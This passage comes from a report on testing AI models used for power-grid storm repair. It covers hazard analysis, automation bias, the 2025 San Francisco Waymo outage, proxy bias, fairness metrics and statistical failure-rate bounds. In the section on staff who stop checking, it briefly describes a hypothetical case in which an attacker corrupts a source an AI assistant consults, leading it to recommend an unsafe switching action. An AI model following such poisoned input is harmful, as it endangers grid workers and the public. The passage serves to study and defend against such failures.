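| Meter reports stop, and the software treats silence as "no damage" | A badly hit area drops down the list | 8 | 6 | 7 | 336 |
| Weather feed stops, and the software reuses the last forecast | The ranking ignores the storm's new path | 7 | 3 | 5 | 105 |
| Model predicts damage on sound lines | Crews make wasted trips | 4 | 8 | 3 | 96 |
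| Model ranks a fallen live line too low | Someone touches the line | 10 | 2 | 4 | 80 |

FMEA requires a team to go through every data feed and screen, and produces a list that a manager can act on. It is weaker at finding failures caused by interactions between parts, because the team considers the parts one at a time. A team doing an FMEA of the rental cars could easily have missed the ferry problem.

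The scores are also ordinal, which means they rank failures without showing how far apart they are. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying the scores has no clear meaning. The resulting priorities don't measure risk, because they depend on how the grades are labelled. In the table, wasted trips (96) rank above a possible death from the live line (80). If the team had labelled its top severity grade 15 instead of 10, the order of severity would be the same, but the product for the live line would rise to 120, above both the wasted trips and the weather feed.

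Defenders of the product usually reply that nobody should treat it as a measurement. They say it helps a team sort a long list and argue about the top of it, and that a sensible team deals with anything of severity 9 or 10 whatever the product. That is reasonable, but it means they accept most of the objection. American and German carmakers went further in their joint 2019 handbook, replacing the product with a table that assigns high, medium or low priority to each combination of scores and gives the most weight to severity.

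A team can use both methods. Berger's *STPA Guide* covers the risk priority number alongside STPA. For the storm-outage model, it would make sense to use STPA to find the failures and then test the most severe ones first. An FMEA would suit the data feeds, because their parts are separate.

### Failures particular to learned models

Both methods depend on the team knowing what can go wrong with a model. CISA and its partners list ten risks of AI in operational technology: cyberattack, poor data, drift, lack of explainability, alarm overload, regulatory compliance, dependence on the AI, poor fit with older equipment, added complexity and unreliable output. They say the list is incomplete. It also mixes causes, such as poor data, with project difficulties, such as compliance, so a team still has to work out how each risk could lead to a loss on its own network.

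The most general problem is probably distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained or tested on and the conditions it is used in. For example, if the storm-outage model was trained only on windstorms, it cannot account for the weight of ice on the wires in an ice storm.

The model may also give no warning when conditions go beyond those in its training data. Many forecasting models consist of decision trees, which sort cases by thresholds such as "gusts above 90 km/h". If the strongest gust in the training data was 100 km/h, the trees have no higher threshold, so the model gives a gust of 150 km/h the same prediction and confidence level as one of 100 km/h. A developer can test for this by training the model on moderate storms and testing it on severe ones. A separate check that warns the dispatcher when conditions fall outside the tested range is also useful,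 provided the check has itself been tested.

Sensors can fail silently or send wrong values. Many electricity meters transmit a last message when they lose power, but the message needs a working network. If the phone mast has also failed, meters in the worst-hit streets send the fewest reports. Software that assumes the power is on wherever no report arrives will then send repair crews elsewhere. Wrong values can be harder to spot than missing ones, since a wind gauge stuck at 40 km/h still gives a plausible reading.

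Drift develops more slowly. CISA and its partners describe models that lose accuracy as they receive data unlike their training data, and note that changes to the operator's own processes can cause this. If the distributor replaces the old poles in one district, the model may keep predicting damage there for years. A test before deployment cannot rule out drift, but an analysis can identify the changes most likely to cause it, so the distributor knows when to test again.

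The agencies also want operators to compare a system's false alarms with the number of real events, because even a low false-alarm rate can be burdensome when events are rare. In the storm that damaged 500 sections of line, the model correctly predicted 450 of them. If the network has 20,000 sections and the model also flags 5% of the 19,500 undamaged ones, it raises 975 false alarms, and about two thirds of its 1,425 warnings are false. Dispatchers who learn this may start to ignore the warnings.

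### Staff who stop checking

Staff can also trust a model too much. In official guidance, CISA and its partners warn that operators may miss safety information that the AI misses, and may lose the skills they need to work without the AI. The first warning has experimental support. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People without the aid did better at monitoring. Those with it missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its wrong recommendations even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted them.

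A laboratory flight task differs from work in a control room, but Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the wider research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and found the same tendency in experts and novices. They concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it, and that people check automation least when other tasks compete for their attention. A dispatcher sending out crews after a storm has to handle such competing tasks.

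This matters because the agencies' advice relies heavily on training, such as teaching staff to check an AI's output against other sensors or their own senses. Such training may well preserve manual skills, but a developer shouldn't assume that it will make a dispatcher catch the model's mistakes. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe a hypothetical case on a transmission grid in which an attacker corrupts a source that an AI assistant consults, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action, and a tired operator accepts it because it looks consistent with procedure. A distributor could test something similar by planting errors in the ranking during a storm exercise and counting how many the dispatchers catch.

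### One event, several failures

The failures above are more dangerous when they happen together, as they tend to in storms. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several parts or safeguards at once. A severe storm makes the distributor depend on the model more than on any other day. It also cuts the telemetry (the meter and sensor readings that the model receives), creates conditions outside the training data and leaves the dispatcher no time to check. Someone who considered these four problems separately might judge each one manageable by assuming that the other safeguards still worked.

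In an aviation example from Leveson and Thomas, a manufacturer calculated that the cells of its lithium-ion aircraft battery would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system meant to clear smoke from a battery failure by opening valves. The battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered this system, so the valves could not move and the smoke had no effective way out.

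Thapa and colleagues point out that a common cause, such as a fault in a shared AI supplier, data source or cloud service, can also affect otherwise independent organisations. If neighbouring distributors bought the same outage model, they could all underestimate the same storm, and each might lend crews to the others just before needing them itself.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and driverless taxis run by Waymo stopped at darkened junctions. Waymo published its first account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), within days. It designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote worker for confirmation before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in these requests, and the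 backlog left some cars waiting in the road.

Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and that they had no notable difficulty for the first few hours. At about 3 pm the company began to call some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. Requests rose far above normal at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. It recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and after over 96% of them the car drove on by itself.

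The city's account is harsher. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported from a March 2026 hearing that Waymo's cars had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and emergency staff once waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo apologised at the hearing, after writing in its January filing that it could not speculate about the emergency services' experience.

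SFCTA's figures mostly match the filing. It counts at least 63 cars that someone had to retrieve by hand, just under 4% of the 1,593 stops, which is consistent with the filing. Its statement that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled is not consistent, because only 829 were in the area. SFCTA probably counted stops as cars. Waymo makes a fair point that its total includes stops for ordinary congestion. But the filing doesn't show how long stops lasted beyond the two-minute threshold, and at the hearing the company declined to reveal how long cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it had per car. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how close the system was to its limit on an ordinary day.

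The problem arose because many cars sent requests at once, so a test of one car at one dark signal would probably have gone well. If remote staff can answer ten requests a minute and twelve arrive, 120 requests are waiting after an hour, and each waiting car adds to the congestion around it. In STPA's terms, the instruction to proceed came too late. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if remote staff treat every car as a separate case. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was young, and they had worked in smaller outages. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem was a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software.

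The outage was also a common cause of several failures. It darkened the signals, which led to the requests, and it cut power at Waymo's facilities. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that it also knocked out mobile phone networks. In its two accounts, Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests and does not mention the networks, so it is unclear how much, if at all, the network failures contributed. The Voice of San Francisco's report on the hearing says Waymo also underestimated how long the disruption would last, partly because the utility's estimates for restoring power were too optimistic.

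Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests. It can also tell the whole fleet about a regional outage so that cars don't have to ask for help at dark signals, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. This should prevent another backlog if the message reaches the cars. A tester would want to know what the cars do when the outage also cuts the network that carries the message.

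A more decisive car can also make the opposite mistake and move too soon. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026. Some had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The earlier fix, made after cars stayed stopped for too long in December 2025, may or may not have contributed. But police direct traffic by hand in a power cut, so an analysis of that fix should have covered both errors.

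### Limits of hazard analysis

Hazard analysis does not show how often a failure will happen. The likelihood scores in an FMEA are judgements, and STPA does not produce a probability. Leveson and Thomas defend this by arguing that probabilities make sense only for random events, such as metal fatigue, and that software and people do not fail randomly. This is slightly overstated, because although a program may always respond identically to identical data, storms arrive partly by chance. A developer can therefore still estimate how often the model will meet conditions it handles badly.

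The other limit is what the analysts think to include. Leveson and Thomas say that STPA can reveal early the "unknown unknowns" that engineers used to discover only in operation, but it can do so only if the relevant people and equipment are on the analysts' diagram. The handbook advises analysts to draw the system's boundary around what its designers can control, and a developer who did this would leave out the phone network and the distributor's faulty map. Even long experience leaves gaps. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep meeting situations they aren't prepared for as the company expands to 15 US cities. A developer of the storm-outage model could find more of these gaps by going through the diagram with dispatchers and line crews, who have seen storms missing from the data.

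## Measuring bias before deployment

A developer can measure bias by comparing a model's predictions of storm damage with the actual damage in each district. But no record of the damage is complete, and if the record has the same gaps as the training data, the comparison will not reveal the bias. Dispatchers and line crews often know which neighbourhoods rarely phone in faults, so the developer needs to consult them before making the comparison.

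Developers and buyers also need to agree on what they mean by "bias". US federal procurement rules use the word for political slant. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells agencies to buy large language models only if they meet its principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A language model could meet both principles and still rank one district's faults last. The order covers only language models, so it would not apply to the usual outage model. "Automation bias" refers to a fault in the people who use a model, the tendency to trust a machine too much.

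### Where bias comes from

Some places are missing from the data, and some people may be too. *EAGLE-I*, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's record of power outages, gives the number of customers without power in each US county every 15 minutes, but utilities report to it unevenly. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026), a study of outage prediction, excluded counties that reported on fewer than half the days from 2022 to 2024, which cut the total from 3,031 to 2,491. Excluding them is a sensible way to get clean data, but nobody can check the predictions for those 540 counties. Ofgem also warns that digitally excluded customers may be poorly represented in the data used to train AI.

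Sensors can be scarcer or less accurate for some groups. If an electricity distributor fitted smart meters in its newer suburbs first, the model will detect damage there sooner. In health care, *From Algorithm to Bedside* cites evidence that pulse oximeters, the clips that read blood oxygen through a fingertip, miss dangerously low levels three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Any model that uses those readings starts with the same error.

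Past decisions are another source of bias. If dispatchers have sent crews to the city centre first for twenty years, a model trained to copy their choices will do the same, whatever the reason for the habit.

The hardest source of bias to detect is probably the proxy, a quantity that a model learns to predict because nobody recorded the one that matters. The storm-outage model should predict faults, but the distributor's records may be mostly residents' reports.

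### Reports as a proxy for faults

Suppose a storm causes 100 faults in each of two districts, Hillside and Riverside. Residents report 80 of them in Hillside and 40 in Riverside. A model trained on these reports predicts twice as much damage in Hillside, so a distributor with 30 crews sends 20 to Hillside and 10 to Riverside. Each Hillside crew has five faults to repair and each Riverside crew has ten.

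The developer then tests the model on a similar storm. The model predicts 80 faults in Hillside and 40 in Riverside, and residents report the same numbers, so the test shows no error in either district. But the model has missed 20% of the actual faults in Hillside and 60% in Riverside. Collecting more resident reports would not help, because reports from new storms would show the same two-to-one ratio.

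*Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) shows that testing a model only against residents' reports can be badly misleading. The researchers combined 9.6 million reports of problems in New York City with about a million government inspections, and tried to remove inspections prompted by a report. A model trained only on reports predicted later reports fairly well, with a correlation of 0.54 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship), but its correlation with inspectors' ratings was only 0.10. A model trained on both kinds of data had a correlation of 0.24 with reports and 0.53 with inspectors' ratings. A developer who tested against reports alone would have wrongly chosen the first model, despite its much weaker match with inspectors' ratings. The inspections covered five kinds of problem, such as street damage and rats, but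 none was electrical, so the gap may be larger or smaller for power lines.

A low count of reports can mean few faults or few people reporting them. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) distinguishes the two using duplicate reports. The first report of a fallen tree establishes that the problem exists, and the rate of further reports until the city inspects it shows how readily people in that area report. If ten problems each stay open for ten days after the first report and attract 20 more reports between them, the rate is 20 reports in 100 days, or 0.2 a day. The average delay before a first report is then 1/0.2, or five days.

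Liu and colleagues applied the method to requests about New York's street trees and estimated that comparable hazards took an average of 2.2 days to be reported in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. Reporting was faster where more residents were white, had higher incomes or had college degrees. The method requires people to report independently and at a steady rate, so it is better suited to trees that fall on ordinary days than to those that fall during storms, when phone lines are busy and neighbours assume somebody else has called.

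The closest real case to the storm-outage model comes from Tallahassee, Florida. City officials said they often set the order of repairs by the number of requests from each area, according to *Uncertainty-aware Predict-Then-Optimize Framework for Equitable Post-Disaster Power Restoration* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). After Hurricane Michael in 2018, areas with ten or fewer requests had outages 34% longer than the others. Poorer areas also waited longer, with a correlation of -0.61 between income and outage length.

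Jiang and colleagues attribute this to residents in disadvantaged areas knowing less about how to submit a request. That may well be right, but an area can also file few requests because few homes there lost power, and a city that reconnects the most people first would reach that area late. Their data come from one city and one hurricane, and comparing outage lengths does not separate the two explanations.

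### The health-cost proxy

The best-known study of a biased proxy is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019), which examined a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra care. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the study used records of 49,618 primary care patients at an academic hospital, 6,079 of them Black and 43,539 white. Industry estimates at the time suggested that such tools were applied to about 200 million Americans a year.

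Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm used to select patients for extra help. They compared Black and white patients with the same risk score and found that the Black patients were sicker. The algorithm predicted future spending on a patient, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

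As with the storm reports, a test against the proxy would have found little wrong. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later study of the same problem, notes that the cost predictions were equally good for both groups. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with a measure of illness.

The result is seven years old and, as Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledged, concerns one algorithm at one medical centre. They later developed a fairer version, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. Later work has made this kind of proxy easier to catch. The study of implicit and explicit biases compared three possible targets for the model (total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions) and found that a race-balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the data, was enough to identify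 the least biased one. A distributor could likewise compare reports, meter alarms and completed repairs as targets before choosing one.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines the related question of which information to give a model that has to learn from a proxy. Adding a variable can make the model's predictions worse. Smartphone ownership, for example, would help the storm-outage model predict reports, and so raise its score when tested against reports, but would push its predictions further from the real damage.

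### Measuring errors by group

Once a developer has a reasonable record of the real damage, there are several ways to compare districts. Four are in common use:

- The selection rate is the share of all line sections that the model flags as damaged.
- The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of damaged sections that it misses.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of undamaged sections that it flags.
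- Calibration by group means that a predicted probability is equally accurate everywhere. Of the sections given a 30% chance of damage, about 30% should turn out to be damaged in every district.

When a model gives only a yes or no, developers often use positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged sections that are actually damaged, in place of calibration. Research papers have their own names for equality on these measures. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* defines "demographic parity" as equal selection rates, "equal opportunity" as equal rates of finding true cases, and "equalized odds" as equal opportunity plus equal false-positive rates.

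A model usually cannot perform equally across groups on all of these measures. Suppose an inland district and a coastal district each have 1,000 line sections, and a storm damages 100 sections inland and 300 on the coast. The base rates, or shares of sections damaged, are 0.1 and 0.3. In each district, the model finds 80% of the damaged sections, and 80% of the sections it flags are damaged.

| | Inland | Coastal |
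|---|---|---|
| Damaged sections | 100 | 300 |
| Flagged correctly | 80 | 240 |
| Flagged wrongly | 20 | 60 |
| Selection rate | 10% | 30% |
| False-negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 2.2% (20 of 900) | 8.6% (60 of 700) |

The false-positive rate is almost four times as high on the coast, although the model is equally good at finding damage in both places and its flags are equally trustworthy. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this follows from an identity, where p is the base rate:

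FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

In a district with N sections, the model correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, here 0.2/0.8, or a quarter. Dividing the number of false flags by the N × (1 − p) undamaged sections gives the false-positive rate. The rate is 0.111 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 2.2%, inland and 0.429 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 8.6%, on the coast.

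If two groups have different base rates and the model makes mistakes, a developer who equalises the positive predictive value and the false-negative rate across the groups cannot also equalise the false-positive rate. Chouldechova studied this problem in a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and the tool's error rates differed widely between the two groups.

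The identity holds for any base rates, including incorrect ones. If Hillside and Riverside have 1,000 sections each, their true base rates are both 10%, but a developer working from reports would calculate 8% and 4%. The developer might then accept unequal error rates as mathematically necessary, even though the difference in base rates came only from differences in reporting.

### Choosing which error to equalise

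Some philosophers and statisticians think unequal false-positive rates are weak evidence of unfairness. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that poor calibration or unjustified differences in thresholds show that someone faced an unfairly high risk of error, but unequal false-positive rates do not. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) adds that a group's false-positive rate can fall without any improvement in the decisions, because it depends on how many people in the group were never at much risk. For example, if the developer added 2,000 coastal sections of buried cable that no storm can damage, the 60 false alarms would be out of 2,700 undamaged sections. The coastal rate would fall to 2.2%, the same as the inland rate, but crews would still make the same journeys.

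Equalising false-positive rates can also make a model worse for one group. In a worked example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the base rates are 50% in one group and 30% in the other. Lowering the threshold for the second group equalises the false-positive rates by raising that group's false-positive rate to 26.9%.

These are good objections to using the false-positive rate as a general test of fairness, but they matter less where a false alarm itself does harm. The choice of measure depends on what harm each kind of error causes and who suffers it.

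For the repair ranking, the developer should first compare false-negative rates across districts, because a missed fault leaves a household without power, while a false alarm mostly wastes a crew's time. Positive predictive value (PPV) matters too, since dispatchers may ignore flags from a district with many false alarms. If dispatchers see probabilities, calibration matters more than either. Equal selection rates would be a poor aim because a district with three times the damage needs more crews. They might suit routine pole inspections, which every district is supposed to receive.

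If the model controlled switches, a false positive could cut off power to customers on a street for no reason, so the false-positive rate would deserve much more weight.

None of these rates measures how long residents wait for power. A developer can replay past storms through the ranking and compare the hours without power for similar faults. Jiang and colleagues compared both the average outage length and the full spread between income groups. The spread is useful because two districts can have the same average wait even if a few streets in one of them go without power for a week.

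### Evidence from streets and dispatch rooms

Research on driverless cars has concentrated on false negatives because a car may hit a pedestrian it has not detected. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors and found significant bias against children. It also found differences by gender at night, but detection was balanced overall between people with lighter and darker skin. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers have found lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light. Both findings can be true if the gap occurs only in poor light, because an overall average would hide it.

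Khoshkdahan and colleagues looked for bias against groups that nobody would think to protect by law. They ran eight detectors on about 195,000 images of pedestrians from 31 European cities and found higher miss rates for people seen from the side or standing with their legs together. Pedestrians seen from the side are often crossing the road. An outage model might similarly perform badly for homes at the end of a long single line in every district, without any district's average showing it.

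Researchers can test language models differently, by changing one detail and keeping everything else the same. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 15 pairs of invented emergency calls, in English and Mandarin. The models assigned each call one of five priority levels, producing 19,800 outputs. When the call described violence in progress, mentioning the suspect's race, gender or religious dress changed the priority by an average of only 0.015 of a level. The average change was 0.207 of a level in ambiguous calls, which also accounted for every shift of half a level or more.

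The direction of the bias also varied. Signs that a man was Muslim raised the priority of a call about a bag left in the subway but lowered the priority of a call about someone loitering near a monument, so the two effects would partly cancel out in a simple average. The effect of gender was about twice as large in Mandarin as in English, while the effect of race was about half as large. In the tests for race and religion, the comparison calls didn't describe the person, so some of the measured effect may come from including a description rather than from the group described.

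*LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to 3,157 written street scenes. A small Qwen-3 model stopped for 61% of pedestrians described as female and 92% of those whose gender was not mentioned. It stopped for only 10% of those described as paralysed. GPT-4o almost always stopped, and most of its differences were not statistically significant.

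Newer models have replaced most of those in both studies, and neither study tested a system in service. The figures are therefore a poor guide to what a utility would buy today. The method is still useful, and the dispatch calls showed that a test set full of clear-cut cases can miss the bias entirely. A developer could take one fault record, change only whether the resident reported it by app or by phone, and check that the fault's place in the ranking stays the same.

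### Small groups

In the storm described at the start, the model found 10 of the 40 damaged sections in the tenth district, or 25%. With only 40 cases, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 40%. That is wide, but even its upper end is far below the 96% the model achieved elsewhere, so the developer can be confident that something is wrong. If the district had only four damaged sections and the model found three, that conclusion would be unsafe, because a model that finds 96% of damage will miss at least one of four damaged sections about 15% of the time.

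Even the first interval is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if the 40 faults were independent. They all happened in one storm, and a single wrong wind forecast for one valley could have caused most of the misses. Results from several storms would be more convincing than more faults from one, especially for small areas, where predictions are rough. *Census Tract-Level Power Outage Prediction and Sensitivity Analysis During Extreme Events* (2026) describes a model that explained only 11.6% of the variation in outage size across Detroit's neighbourhoods and storms, and recommends it for ranking areas by risk but not for predicting exact numbers.

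Checking many groups can make a model appear biased when it isn't. If a developer compares 20 groups that the model treats identically, at the usual 5% significance level, on average one will appear to differ by chance. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) gives methods for searching many overlapping groups while accounting for this. The paper applied them to data on 6,781 defendants and traced the high false-positive rate among Black defendants mainly to younger ones, a pattern that a comparison by race alone would have missed.

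Very large datasets make trivial differences look important. With 100,000 people in each group, the difference between miss rates of 10% and 11% is statistically significant by any standard test. Khoshkdahan and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's h, which measures the size of a gap and does not grow with the number of cases. They treat values of 0.6 or more as high. The gap between 10% and 11% has an h of about 0.03, while the gap between the tenth district and the others has an h of about 1.7. A gap with a small h can still be serious, as when a moving car misses one more pedestrian in every hundred.

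### Testing without sensitive data

A developer rarely knows which customers are disabled or belong to an ethnic minority. Privacy law may mean that the operator has to run the comparison between groups and share only the totals with the developer, and even totals can identify people if a district contains just two homes with ventilators.

The usual substitute is to compare areas, as Jiang and colleagues did with average income. This works for harms that affect a whole neighbourhood, such as a missing phone mast, but it cannot detect a model that neglects disabled people, who live in every district. British distributors keep priority services registers of customers who need extra help, and could compare waiting times for registered and unregistered homes. People who need extra help but have never heard of the register would be counted in the wrong group, and they may be the same people who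 do not report faults.

Yoldas and colleagues took another approach for models that interpret images. They asked each model to guess a pedestrian's characteristics, then compared its decisions across those guesses. The test needs no true labels, but it can show only whether a model treats people differently when it takes them to be, say, elderly, and not how elderly people actually fare. GPT-4o refused to guess, so the researchers had to leave it out.

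### Reducing bias and what it costs

The most reliable way to correct a bad proxy is to measure directly what it stands for. Suppose a distributor sends patrols down randomly chosen streets in Hillside and Riverside after a storm, and they find 20 faults in each district. Residents had reported 16 of those in Hillside and 8 in Riverside, which gives reporting rates of 80% and 40%. Dividing each district's total reports (80 in Hillside and 40 in Riverside) by its reporting rate gives an estimate of 100 faults in each. The streets must be chosen at random, because patrols that followed up reports would find only faults that residents had already reported.

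The correction is imprecise because there are so few faults. Riverside's reporting rate could plausibly be between about 22% and 61%, so its true number of faults could be between about 65 and 180. Patrols also use staff the distributor needs for repairs. Completed repair records take less staff time and should include most line damage, since power seldom returns to a damaged line until someone has fixed it. However, they show when a crew found a fault, not when it happened.

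Utilities do not always make these checks, even when they use a model instead of inspection. *Auditing Recorded Predictive Lead Service-Line Classifications Against Physical Verification* (Sohail, 2026) examined New York State's records of which water pipes contain lead. US rules let a water utility classify a pipe with a predictive model instead of digging it up. Of 153 localities that had done this for at least 100 addresses, 75 had recorded the same material for every one of those addresses.

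A finding of no lead at any modelled address can be correct in a town without lead pipes, but in seven localities the utility's own physical checks contradicted it. New York City's records show no lead at any of 43,215 modelled addresses, whereas about 10% of the pipes it excavated elsewhere in the city contained lead. The modelled homes are mostly newer, which explains about a third of the gap, and Sohail estimates that 1,150 to 1,450 of them have lead pipes on the public side. Sohail does not conclude that the model is inaccurate, because the city may have sent crews to check the doubtful cases and recorded the model's prediction only for the rest. In 23 localities nobody had physically verified any pipes, so no comparison was possible.

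Even with better data, there may be a trade-off between speed and equality. With the corrected figures, the distributor would send 15 crews to each district. Riverside's load would fall from ten faults per crew to 6.7, but Hillside's would rise from five to 6.7, so people in Hillside would wait longer. Liu and colleagues found the same trade-off in New York. If the city dealt with its most dangerous tree problems equally fast everywhere, Queens would get help about 2.5 times as quickly as now, and Manhattan about half as quickly.

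The trade-off can disappear if the current order of repairs is inefficient. In a simulation based on the Tallahassee data, Jiang and colleagues' method for limiting inequality cut the average outage from 57.5 hours to 45.8 and halved the gap between income groups. Most of that improvement came from better planning in general, since another method with no fairness goal reached 47.5 hours and cut the gap by about 42%. The simulation used a single repair team and sampled its repair times from past records, so the gains would probably be smaller in a real storm.

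Mao, Mehrani and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Power Fairly*, separate two aims that can conflict, giving every area similar service and giving priority to areas where residents are less able to cope with an outage. In their simulation of a small standard test network, some repair plans achieved both aims at a lower cost than the plan that aimed only at similar service. The vulnerability scores were illustrative, and Mao and colleagues do not expect the two aims to be compatible on every network.

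Their simulation also shows that when an area is cut off from every source of power, only an earlier repair helps it, so the order of repairs has to change. Areas that are reconnected but short of power can share the available power more evenly without changing the repair schedule. A developer who adjusted only the storm-outage model's damage predictions could influence the repair order, but not how power is shared, which depends on how the distributor runs its network.

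## Estimating how often a system will fail

Suppose the distributor lets the storm-outage model operate its switches. The worst failure on the hazard list is a command that puts current into a line while a crew is handling it. The developer replays 30,000 switching decisions from past storms and finds no such command. This result puts an upper limit on the failure rate but doesn't show that the rate is zero. The limit depends on how much the 30,000 cases resemble each other, and it holds only for storms like those in the test.

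### What a clean test record shows

If every decision has the same probability p of failing, and each fails independently of the others, the chance of n decisions in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record is usually taken as the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure. For 30,000 decisions without a failure, the upper limit on p is 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000.

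The 95% confidence in this limit means that if the true failure rate were above 1 in 10,000, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. This is not the same as a 95% chance that the model is safe enough, because that chance also depends on what the developer knew about the model before the test.

A single failure changes the 3 in the formula to 4.7, so one failure in 30,000 decisions raises the limit from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,300. The developer would need about 47,000 decisions in total, with no further failures, to bring the limit back to 1 in 10,000. Correcting the model and continuing the count would overstate the evidence, because the correction may have introduced a new fault.

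### Storms are not independent trials

As with the missed faults in the tenth district, one wrong wind forecast can spoil many decisions in the same storm. Suppose the 30,000 decisions come from 300 storms, with 100 decisions in each. The usual correction is the design effect, the factor by which correlation within groups inflates the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of cases in each storm and ρ (rho) is the correlation between cases in the same storm. With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9. Dividing 30,000 by 10.9 gives an effective sample of about 2,750, and the rule of three then gives an upper limit of about 1 in 900. This is an approximation, but it shows how much correlation within storms can reduce the effective sample.

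| Correlation within storms | Effective sample | Upper limit on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | about 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.1 | about 2,750 | 1 in 900 |
| 1 | 300 | 1 in 100 |

Replaying more decisions from the same storms would barely help, because with a correlation of 0.1 each storm counts as at most ten independent cases, however many decisions it contains. To reach 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 3,270 storms, and a distributor with ten serious storms a year would take more than three centuries to record them.

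The correlation is also hard to estimate, because a record with no failures contains no information about whether failures cluster. A developer could estimate it from smaller errors, such as commands that came too late, by assuming that dangerous errors cluster to the same degree. Reporting the limit for several values of the correlation would be prudent.

### Reliability bands

Engineers already have a scale for failure rates in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the most demanding. According to Britain's safety regulator, HSE, engineers use the probability of failure on demand for a system that has to act no more than once a year, and the failure rate per hour for one that acts more often or continuously. For each band, the table adds the minimum amount of independent,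 failure-free testing needed to reach it under the rule of three.

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Clean demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 300 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 30 million (3,400 years) |
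| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion | 300 million (34,000 years) |

If the 30,000 clean decisions were independent, they would put the switching model at the edge of SIL 4 on the per-demand scale, but with a correlation of 0.1 they support only SIL 2.

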